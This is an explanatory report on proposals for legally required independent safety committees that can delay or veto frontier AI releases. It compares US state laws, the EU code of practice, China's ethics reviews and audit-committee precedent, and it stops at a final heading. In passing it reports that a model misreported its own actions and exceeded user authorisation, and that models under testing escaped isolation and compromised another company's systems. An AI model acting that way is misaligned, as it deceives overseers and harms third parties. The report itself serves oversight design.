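# Legally required independent safety committees with power over the release of frontier AI models

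## How a frontier model is released and where a safety committee fits

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Laws usually identify such models by the computing power used to train them. The companies that train them, called frontier developers, largely decide for themselves when a model is ready for customers. One proposal would legally require each developer to have a safety committee, which is a standing body inside the company, usually made up of board members, that oversees safety. Its members would be independent of management and could delay or stop a model's release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, already have some of these features.

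### From training to the public

Most leading developers follow a safety framework, a set of published rules for testing dangerous capabilities and choosing safeguards. Anthropic published the first, and the research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the steps before release in enough detail to trace one model through them. The example here is Astra, which OpenAI assessed in the summer of 2026.

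OpenAI first tests a model for three kinds of dangerous capability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and the ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at "High" significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at "Critical" creates a new kind of danger. Staff run automated tests and compare the results with scores fixed in advance. If the results are unclear, they can call for slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to draw out the dangerous behaviour. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because an attacker would try to get round the refusals, and they treat the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do. The findings go into a Capabilities Report.

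OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, disclosed early evidence that Astra might be Critical in the cyberattack category. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level. It found that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under the 2025 rules, a Critical finding takes effect long before release, because OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was also rewriting those rules and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a score).

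Next, staff choose safeguards and write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, matches each with a protection, gives evidence that the protection works and estimates the remaining risk. Some protections are aimed at malicious users: training the model to refuse harmful requests, watching for suspicious patterns of use, and limiting access to people whose identity the company has checked. Others, such as restricting the model's permissions or having a second AI system monitor it, guard against the model itself acting in ways nobody asked for.

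Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff from across the company. Its members can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. OpenAI's leadership appoints them to one-year terms and names the chair. Leadership can also decide without the group, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster".

The chief executive or a designee then makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European rules, adds a written justification for accepting that risk, including the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification.

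In the last step, company leaders brief the board's Safety and Security Committee on the safety tests for major releases, as OpenAI announced when it made the committee independent. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, but the 2025 text gives the power to reverse a decision to the board.

Developers sometimes hold back a model they had planned to release. OpenAI had planned to put a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and its coding tool in October 2026. In *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, the Chinese journalist 吕 (2026) reported that internal tests showed the model had become worse in two respects: it did not always describe its own actions accurately, and it sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) traced the decision to delay the model to concerns among the company's researchers and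 quoted its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Neither journalist mentions the board committee, and on the public evidence, management stopped this release itself.

### Where internal deployment begins

A model can do a great deal of work before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the model runs in sealed-off computing environments. Internal deployment begins when staff take it out of isolation and use it for their ordinary work. It can then reach the internet and the company's chat channels, source code and computing infrastructure, according to a Japanese summary of the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards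 before the model moves to each new stage.

A committee that votes only on the public release acts late. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of one model exposed failures that earlier tests had missed, which led the company to pause access. Harm can come even earlier. OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that models under internal testing broke out of their isolation and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. These models were still at the research stage, so a vote on internal deployment would also have come too late.

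There are at least three points at which a committee could step in: before training continues, before staff begin to use the model, and before the public does. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a check at the first of these points, requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Early checks are difficult because models change constantly during development and part-time directors cannot vote on every version, so somebody has to decide which changes are large enough to bring to them.

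### Boards, directors and their duties

A company's board of directors is the group with final authority over the company. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors. The directors hire and can dismiss the chief executive, approve the largest decisions, and leave daily business to management.

A board committee is a smaller group of directors that the board has given a particular task, such as overseeing the accounts or setting executives' pay. Ordinarily it has only the powers the board gives it, and the board can take them back. One reason to want a statute is that a legislature can give a committee powers directly, which the board cannot take away.

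An independent director does not work for the company and has no other tie to it or its managers that could sway the director's judgment. How well this works depends on which ties are tested for, since a director with no job or contract at the company may still owe the seat to the people whose decisions are under review.

Directors also owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and to put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own. In the United States, a director who holds back a profitable product rarely breaches these duties, because courts generally defer to business decisions that directors make in good faith and on adequate information. The law also seldom requires a board to be cautious.

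A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as the shareholders' interests. OpenAI and Anthropic both have this form. It gives directors a stronger legal basis for choosing safety over revenue, but it does not specify which models they should hold back. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders with a large enough stake, not members of the public, can sue to enforce the stated purpose.

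### Advice, delay and veto

Suppose testers find that a new model refuses to help with a biological weapon but helps when the user rewords the request. The committee's options depend on which power it holds.

If a safety committee can only advise, its members can write to the chief executive to recommend delaying the release, but the chief executive can still release the model on schedule.

With a delay power, the members can hold the release for a fixed time, such as thirty days, or until a stated condition is met, such as a new filter blocking the reworded requests in a repeat test. The release then goes ahead, even if some members remain uneasy.

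A veto is the power to forbid the release outright, and management cannot overrule it. Committee members could refuse the release even after the filter had passed its test, for example because they doubted that the test covered enough ways of rewording the request.

In practice, the powers to advise, delay and veto overlap. A delay that ends only when the company meets an impossible condition amounts to a veto, and a long enough delay may have the same effect in a market where rivals release models every few weeks. Advice can also carry more weight if disagreements must be escalated to the full board or a regulator, because a chief executive who ignores it then has to defend that choice to them.

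### Three ways a committee comes to exist

Some companies set up a safety committee voluntarily. OpenAI created one in 2024, and its first task was to review the company's safety processes over 90 days and report to the full board. Companies can also expand oversight powers voluntarily, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it revised its policy to let its trust request outside review of the company's risk reports. Voluntary arrangements are quick to make and can be tailored to the company, but whoever makes them can usually change them.

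Other committees are based on a settlement or a regulator's order, typically when a company wants something from the authorities or has done something wrong. OpenAI's committee gained this second basis in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware made oversight by its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure its business (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). Such an agreement gives a public official a say in whether the company keeps its commitments, but it binds only the company that signed it, and its terms reflect what each side could get at the time.

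A legislature can also require a committee by statute. Congress did this with audit committees, which oversee the accounts of companies listed on American stock exchanges. A statute binds even companies that would never have volunteered, and no board can repeal it. But it is slow to amend, which is a drawback in a field where one developer decided after sixteen months that its own safety rules needed rewriting.

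### The case for and the case against

The argument for a committee starts with the commercial pressure on the people who decide whether to release a model. A chief executive who is responsible for revenue also accepts the remaining risk, on the advice of staff whom the company's leadership appoints for a year at a time. O'Brien noted that critics have accused OpenAI of rushing products to market to stay ahead, and Anthropic released a faster model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on the day OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The pressure also shows in OpenAI's 2025 framework, which lets the company adjust its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, provided that OpenAI admits the change publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. The GPT-6.1 decision shows that managers can refuse a release without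 being forced to, but they made it amid an industry-wide call for a slowdown and a day before AI executives were due to meet the US president, so it is weak evidence of what they would do without those circumstances. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, and argued that such choices should not rest solely on a company's voluntary process.

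The objections to such a committee are its cost, the delay it causes and the false comfort it may give. Members need expert staff and access to the tests to judge a model for themselves, and the company has to pay for both. Delay holds back useful models along with dangerous ones, and a developer with a more compliant committee may take the market. False comfort seems the most serious objection. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, an article in The Next Web, pointed out that a central risk function can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. The same could happen to a committee. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode told O'Brien that OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general might matter a great deal or might prove to be "words on paper". A weak committee could leave the public worse off than having none if regulators relax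 because it exists.

### Four questions to ask of any committee

How much a safety committee should reassure people depends on details that its name does not reveal. Four questions uncover those details. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a convenient example to test them on, although it is a staff body and does not claim to be independent.

- **Who appoints and removes its members?** Leadership appoints the advisory group, so its members depend on the people they advise.
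- **What can it stop?** The group can stop nothing. For a stronger body the answer should cover training and internal use as well as public release.
- **What does it learn?** Here the group does well, since it receives both reports and can ask for more tests. A board committee that hears only management's summary may have far more power and much less to go on.
- **Who enforces its decisions?** If management releases a model against a committee's orders, someone must be able to go to court, impose a penalty or have the model withdrawn. For a committee that exists only by company policy, that someone is usually the board, which could also abolish the committee.

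## What AI laws and proposals require inside the company

As of December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union requires a frontier developer to have a committee that can stop a release. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish a description of their internal governance and follow it. A voluntary European code goes further and treats oversight by a board committee, or a similar independent body, as the normal arrangement. China comes closest to the proposal, because organisations there that do certain kinds of AI work must submit it to an ethics review committee, which can reject it.

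### Three state laws

California acted first, with *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects, two of which bear on who makes decisions. The company must describe how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house, and the "internal governance practices" that ensure staff follow the framework.

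SB 53 does not require a committee or a named safety officer. A company whose chief executive alone decided every release would comply with these provisions if its framework described that arrangement and the company followed it.

SB 53 mentions directors only in its whistleblower provisions. Companies must give staff who work on the gravest risks an anonymous way to report a danger to the public or a breach of the law. Officers and directors must receive these reports, with the company's responses, at least once a quarter, but anyone accused in a report does not receive it. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* presents such channels as a way to surface early warnings. The warnings would be useful to a safety committee because they do not depend on management's briefings. However, a model can go from testing to public release in less than a quarter, and the law does not specify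 what directors must do with the reports.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's ten subjects almost word for word, except that developers must describe their practices "in detail". The original version had two stricter provisions that the amended text dropped. It required developers to designate senior compliance personnel, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, and it prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the original version in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended text in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

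New York set up an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and the office can write rules. It may consider additional reporting and publication requirements, so it could probably make developers explain their release decisions more fully. Ordering developers to create a committee would be a much bigger step, and they would have a good argument that the office's power to implement the law does not extend that far.

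Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) identified it in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* as the first state law to make developers hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

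The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", although the Act's list of what a framework must contain does not mention such personnel. The requirement may push companies to appoint them, since few would want a published finding that nobody senior was in charge. An auditor could also comment on a weak safety committee. But the audit is annual and checks compliance with the law, so the auditor may not examine a model until months after its release and has no power to withdraw it.

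| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Safety committee | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Named senior officer | Not required | Dropped by amendment | Not required, but auditors assess the role |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
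| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York and Illinois have one rule that can bar a release. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and does not cover the model's safety. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

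### How a voluntary committee can become binding

All three laws penalise a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, which gives voluntary committees legal backing. Suppose a developer's framework requires the safety committee's written consent before any frontier model goes to customers, and management releases a model after the committee refuses. In California, the attorney general could then sue for up to $1 million, even though state law doesn't require the developer to have such a committee.

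The maximum penalty under SB 53 is small relative to developers' revenues. It equals 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenues of $500 million, the threshold for the law's main duties, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The law provides for a civil penalty but not a court order to withdraw the model.

Management could also remove the committee's veto from the framework before releasing a model. A developer that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, so it could remove the veto, release the model the next day and explain the change weeks later. The company would face embarrassment and perhaps resignations, but probably not penalties, as long as it made no false statement about its compliance in the meantime. To protect the veto, a statute would need to prevent the company from amending it alone, or at least delay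 the amendment until a regulator had reviewed it.

Another drawback of enforcing a company's own promises is that it encourages companies to promise less. A developer that commits to a strong committee in its framework takes on a legal risk that a rival with a vague framework avoids. New York's requirement that frameworks be detailed may reduce this problem a little.

Views on this approach differ roughly according to how much people think governments know. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while the technology is moving too fast for settled rules. Companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also treats compulsory transparency as the right place to start. In *Why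 SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scores the law against ten principles, including governance, and finds only partial or vague alignment.

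The critics seem right about internal governance in particular. Evidence about a model's capabilities is hard to get, and there is a reasonable case for waiting for more. Deciding whether a named group of people can block a release is much simpler, because a legislature doesn't need to know what next year's models will do. From 2028, Illinois's auditors will partly address the complaint about verification, but they can only check the governance that a company has chosen to have.

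### The European code

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how to meet those duties. In a statement posted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Code's drafting chairs described it as a voluntary tool, and companies may show compliance in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta declined.

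The Code is far more specific about internal governance than any of the American laws. It divides responsibility for systemic risk among four roles:

- Oversight belongs to a committee of the board's supervisory side, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body such as a council. In a small company one director may do the job.
- Executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates.
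- At least one further executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not run research or product development as well.
- A head of internal audit, or someone in a similar position, gives the overseers assurance that the whole arrangement works.

Signatories also commit to giving these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Companies can easily copy the scheme into their own rules. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, draws on both the Code and SB 53. Its section on risk responsibility covers the allocation of roles and resources, as well as a healthy risk culture.

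The Code is much less clear about what the overseers may do. It commits a company to go ahead with a model only if the company has judged the systemic risks acceptable, but it does not reserve that judgment for the committee. A chief executive could make the decision and inform the committee afterwards, as long as the committee oversaw the general process. The Code also does not set a detailed test of independence. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would probably meet the oversight requirement, and so would a committee with considerably less power.

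Enforcement comes from outside the company. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and have them recalled, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Fines under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which would affect a large developer much more than California's penalties. A signatory that dropped its oversight committee would therefore have to persuade the Commission that it was meeting its duties by other means. But the Code does not give the company's own committee a power equivalent to the Commission's to pull a model off the market.

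### China's ethics review committees

China based its system on research ethics review, in which committees at hospitals and universities have long approved experiments on people. General rules issued in 2023 extended ethics review across science and technology, including AI. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes the central idea as self-review, with primary responsibility resting on the institution. Ten government departments then wrote measures specifically for AI. They adopted the measures on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)*, and published them two weeks later.

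The 2025 draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, translated into English by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, require companies, universities and other organisations that create AI models to set up an ethics review committee or outsource the work to one. Under the 2023 rules, a committee must have at least seven members, with backgrounds in the relevant science, ethics and law, and some must come from outside the organisation. The committee can approve a project, require changes or refuse it.

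The state adds a second review for riskier work. China Electronics News, in a Q&A on the final measures, listed three kinds of development that need it: systems merging humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; models and applications able to mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes; and highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at stake. The company's committee, or an outside service centre, reviews the project first. The company then applies to the authorities, who convene experts to check within 30 days whether the committee's opinion is compliant and reasonable. The committee makes the final decision based on the experts' opinion and normally checks the project again at least every six months. If the ethical risks change significantly, the whole process starts over.

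This has several features that the American and European rules lack. The committee is compulsory and can refuse. It also reviews development work, so it can act before staff or customers use a model. In the most sensitive cases, an outside body checks the committee's judgment, which makes it harder for a company to rely on a compliant one.

It falls short of the proposal in other ways. The 2023 rules tell the organisation under review to protect the committee members' independence, but the organisation chooses those members, so requiring some of them to be outsiders is a weak guarantee. The purposes also differ. CSET says reviewers must confirm that a technology does not endanger human lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) lists human well-being, fairness, controllability and trustworthiness as the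 main criteria. A public chatbot might well need the second review because it can influence opinion. A model that could find software flaws or help to build a weapon would need it only if it also fell into one of the listed groups.

The system is also very new. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported that the government began a pilot programme in selected regions in May 2026 to work out how to carry out the reviews. The concerns it mentioned were algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence. There seems to be no public account yet of a committee refusing a leading developer's model. China has shown that a government can write such a duty into its rules, but not yet that the committees will use their power against their own employers.

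### Proposals for a committee

Researchers began designing committees for AI companies well before legislators took an interest in them. The most detailed work, *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, sets out the choices a company faces about the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. The possible responsibilities include overseeing model releases, advising directors and hearing from whistleblowers. The paper is a guide for companies, so companies still choose who sits on the board and whether its decisions are binding. Reuel later became one of the vice-chairs who led the drafting of the European code's safety chapter.

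In *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett made a narrower proposal for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. He argued that these companies should have an internal team of auditors who are independent of senior management and report directly to the board of directors. The team would give directors information about risks without management filtering it, but would not stop anything itself. Schuett conceded that there was little empirical evidence for the benefits and that much would depend on the auditors' ability and willingness to find fault.

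A survey from the same year, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, suggests that such ideas met little resistance among specialists. Schuett and his colleagues invited 92 experts from companies, universities and civil society, and 51 responded. On average, respondents agreed with all fifty proposed practices, including a risk committee of the board, and 98% agreed that developers should assess risks before deployment and let third parties audit their models. The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Because respondents on average supported every practice, it shows little about what they would give up to get any one of them. Support for a board risk committee also does not imply support for letting that committee overrule the chief executive.

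Shareholders have been much less supportive. In 2024 a proposal for a new board committee to oversee AI at Amazon won roughly a tenth of the votes. Amazon's directors would have chosen the members from among themselves, and the committee would have had no veto over products. Shareholder proposals of this type are normally advisory, so even a majority vote would probably not have required Amazon to create the committee. The low vote is weak evidence that shareholders reject the idea of a safety committee, since large investors often side with management on such questions, but it does suggest that shareholders will not impose one.

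More recent policy work has concentrated on outside checks. Singer and colleagues single out three improvements for California: stronger evaluators, better incident reports and preparation for AI that automates its own research. The main federal bills before Congress would likewise give a public regulator the power to block a model. No bill in Congress or in the three states appears to propose an independent committee inside the company with power over release.

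A legislator who wanted to require such a committee would therefore have to write most of the law from scratch. The European code has usable language on roles and resources, and the Chinese measures include a procedure for outside review. Neither has a strict test of who counts as independent, a rule on who may remove a member, or a remedy if management ignores the committee's refusal to approve a release. Congress settled similar questions for audit committees in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

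## Creating a committee by statute: the audit committee

Audit committees oversee a company's accounts and the outside accountants who check them. American companies had these committees for decades before federal law required them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share markets, encouraged them as early as 1940, and with its support the stock exchanges began requiring them in the 1970s. In December 1999 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq tightened their rules to require at least three members, all independent of management. The *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* then put the committee into federal law and gave it powers that a company's board could no longer withhold.

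### From Enron to the stock exchanges

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after Enron and WorldCom went bankrupt amid revelations of fraudulent accounting and self-dealing by executives. The House held its first hearing on Enron in December 2001, but the legislation stalled until the WorldCom scandal broke the following summer, a few months before congressional elections. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) argues that Congress mostly recycled old ideas. Reformers had promoted independent audit committees for years, and the scandals gave them a chance to have the idea enacted. A legislature pushed into regulating AI developers by an accident would probably also adopt whatever designs had already been proposed. Romano recommended that hurried laws include a fixed date on which Congress must review them, which would suit AI at least as well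 as accounting.

Section 301 of the Act regulates companies indirectly, by requiring the SEC to make the stock exchanges refuse to list any company without a compliant audit committee. The SEC did this through Rule 10A-3, which it explained in *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003). The exchanges then had to write matching standards. Nasdaq's is Rule 5605, according to Securities Law Blog's *Drill Down On NASDAQ Audit Committee Requirements*. Most listed companies had to comply by October 2004 at the latest. A company that fails to comply can lose its listing, which ends trading in its shares on that exchange.

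Congress had to be explicit because states had traditionally regulated corporate governance. In 1990 a federal appeals court struck down an SEC attempt to use exchange rules to guarantee one vote per share, because the agency had exceeded its powers. New York's AI office would risk losing in court for the same reason if it ordered developers to create safety committees.

The rule gives companies several chances to avoid the drastic penalty of delisting. Rule 10A-3 (eCFR, *Listing standards relating to audit committees*) requires a company to tell the exchange promptly once an executive learns of a material breach, and requires the exchange to allow time to fix it. If a committee member stops being independent for reasons beyond their control, the exchange may let them stay until the next annual meeting or for a year, whichever comes first. A newly listed company can start with one independent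 member, but needs an independent majority within 90 days and a fully independent committee within a year.

A company can't avoid the independence test by declining to form an audit committee. If it has none, the law treats the whole board as the committee, so every director must meet the test and the chief executive could not remain on the board. An AI statute could copy this default almost word for word.

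### What the committee must have

Members must be directors who take no other fees from the company and are not affiliated with it. The company must also give the committee four things:

- Direct responsibility for appointing, paying, retaining and overseeing the outside auditor. The auditor reports to the committee, which also settles disagreements between the auditor and management over financial reporting.
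- Procedures for handling complaints about accounting and auditing, including a confidential and anonymous channel for employees.
- Authority to hire its own lawyers and other advisers when it decides it needs them.
- Money for the auditor, the advisers and the committee's ordinary running costs, with the committee deciding how much is appropriate.

The first of these was the biggest change. Boards had previously been free to delegate the relationship with the auditor as they liked, including to the managers whose accounts the auditor was checking. The SEC justified an independent committee on the grounds that managers were under pressure to meet the market's short-term expectations, and that pay tied to the share price could add to this pressure. Managers at an AI company racing to release a model face much the same pressure.

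Sarbanes-Oxley does not give the audit committee power to forbid publication of the accounts. The committee's leverage comes from a separate rule that an independent auditor must certify a company's financial statements. If the auditor refuses to sign, management can't hire a more agreeable firm, because the committee does the hiring. A legislature could do the same for AI by barring a release until an outside assessor, chosen by the safety committee, had reported on the model. Otherwise it would have to give the committee direct power to stop releases, and it could not copy the wording for that from Sarbanes-Oxley.

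Congress required audit committee members to be independent but did not require any of them to be a financial expert. Under Section 407, a company only has to disclose whether its committee includes one and, if not, explain why.

### What the evidence supports

Romano's review suggests that Congress may have had these priorities backwards. She collected sixteen studies of audit committee independence, most of which compared companies with different kinds of committee. Some counted frauds or restatements, which are corrections to published accounts. Others looked at accruals, the entries that record income and costs separately from cash payments and receipts. Researchers estimate what a company's accruals should be and treat a large gap between the estimate and the reported figure as a sign that managers manipulated earnings.

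Of the sixteen studies, ten found no benefit from a fully independent committee, five found a benefit, and one had inconsistent results. Romano considered three of the five favorable studies unreliable. But four of the ten that found no benefit measured the company's overall performance, such as its returns or market value, which is a lot to expect an audit committee to improve. The other twelve studies, which looked at the quality of the accounts, were more evenly split, with six finding no benefit and five finding a benefit, before any allowance for flawed methods.

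The Harvard professors Coates and Srinivasan read the evidence more favourably in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), finding that most studies link greater committee independence with better financial reporting. They and Romano disagree partly because they ask different questions. Both reviews cite a 2002 paper by the accounting scholar April Klein, who found fewer signs of manipulation at companies where independent directors held a majority of the committee, but no significant link with full independence. Romano counted this against the Act, which requires full independence, while Coates and Srinivasan counted it in favour of independence in general. The finding about majorities is probably more useful for an AI developer with no committee at all.

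Comparisons of this kind can't show cause, since a well-run company may choose an independent committee and also keep honest books. Kim and Klein (2017), in *Did the 1999 NYSE and NASDAQ Listing Standard Changes*, later ran a better test using the exchanges' 1999 rule, which forced some of the 1,122 companies they examined to change their committees while others already complied. If investors expected the rule to help, shares in the companies that had to change should have risen as the rule became more likely. Kim and Klein measured returns around eight announcements over about fifteen months and found no significant effect. They also checked restatements, fraud and earnings manipulation for two years after the rule took effect and found virtually no improvement, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Do Investors Benefit from Corporate Audit Committees?* (2017).

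This is the strongest evidence against the mandate, but it has two limits. First, exchange-listed companies already needed an audit committee with an independent majority before 1999, so Kim and Klein could test only the move to full independence and a minimum of three members, not the creation of a committee. Second, share prices measure only the benefits to investors. A safety committee that held back a dangerous model would mainly benefit people who own no shares in the company, and the share price might fall.

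The evidence for expertise is better. Romano described a comparison of 159 companies that had restated their earnings with 159 that had not. Companies with a financial expert on the committee were less likely to have restated, while independence made no difference. Investors also seem to value some kinds of expertise. Defond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees*, measured share returns over three days around 702 appointments made before Sarbanes-Oxley took effect. Prices rose when the new member was an accounting expert, mainly at companies that were already well governed, but did not react to other kinds of financial expert. *Market reaction to voluntary announcements of audit committee appointments*, a smaller study of 136 announcements between 1990 and 2001, also found a positive reaction to financial expertise.

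The final definition of an expert included people without accounting experience, so it covered the group that investors ignored. The equivalent mistake in AI would be to count any career in technology as expertise. Someone who has run a software business may be no better than a retired banker at judging the quality of a test for dangerous capabilities.

Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies of Sarbanes-Oxley as a whole. Manipulation through accruals rose steadily from 1987 to 2002 and then fell, although managers partly compensated by changing real decisions, such as discretionary spending, to hit their targets. In one study, the share of detected corporate frauds that auditors uncovered rose from 6% to 24%. But the Act applied to nearly all large listed companies at once, so researchers had no comparable group outside it, and enforcement and exchange rules changed at about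 the same time. Coates and Srinivasan found no direct evidence that the audit committee rule caused the improvement.

Researchers had more to report about another part of the Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to register, inspect and discipline auditors. They found that 607 of 1,233 small audit firms stopped auditing public companies after the Act, and that their clients received better audits from the firms that replaced them. They credited the PCAOB's inspections. An independent committee can choose its auditor freely and still get a poor audit if the profession is weak, so some of what people attribute to audit committees may be due to the PCAOB.

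### What AI safety has and lacks

Accountants work to common standards that the audited company did not write, whereas AI developers decide for themselves at what point a capability counts as dangerous. Both the American state laws and the European code leave that decision to them. A safety committee can check whether management followed the company's framework. But if the committee thinks the framework itself is too lax, its part-time directors have little outside authority to cite when they argue with the people who built the model.

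Common standards would help, but managers can work around them, as some have in accounting. Before it collapsed in 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers used short-term transactions around the end of reporting periods to make itself look smaller and less indebted. A court-appointed examiner found that its auditor knew about the practice and did not question it.

AI safety has only the beginnings of a licensed outside profession. Illinois's yearly audits will not begin until 2028, and no public body appears to license the auditors or inspect their work. Financial auditing was somewhat better off before 2002. It had state licences and a part-time oversight board dominated by the audit firms, but Congress still decided that this oversight needed replacing. Its replacement, the PCAOB, had more than 600 staff and an annual budget of $180 million by the time of Coates and Srinivasan's review.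 Building a similar body for AI would take years, and most of the people qualified to staff it already work for the developers or want to.

An AI safety committee also has no regular product to check. Companies publish accounts every quarter and every year in much the same form, so an auditor can compare them with earlier accounts and with those of other companies. Companies release frontier models at irregular intervals, and each model may be able to do things that nobody tested for in the last one. An audit committee works mostly on past events, and if it misses something, the company can restate its accounts, at some cost to investors. A safety committee has to decide before the harm occurs, because withdrawing a model doesn't undo what people have already done with it.

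Restatements are also useful because they give researchers failures to count. Yet even with decades of accounts from thousands of companies, researchers still disagree about whether full independence helps. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and the failures that matter most are ones everyone hopes never happen, so statistics are unlikely to settle which design of safety committee works best. A legislature will have to rely more on reasoning and individual cases.

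The audit committee's working powers would transfer more easily to a safety committee. Under California's law, directors receive anonymous staff warnings each quarter. A statute could require those warnings to go straight to the safety committee as they arrive. The rules on advisers and funding need little change, except that the company would also have to pay for computing power and access to models. Control over the auditor may be the most valuable power to borrow. Even under Illinois's independence rules, the developer hires its own auditor. If the safety committee hired the auditor instead, management could not shop for a lenient one, and the committee would have a source of information that did not pass through management first.

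### Which companies the law can reach

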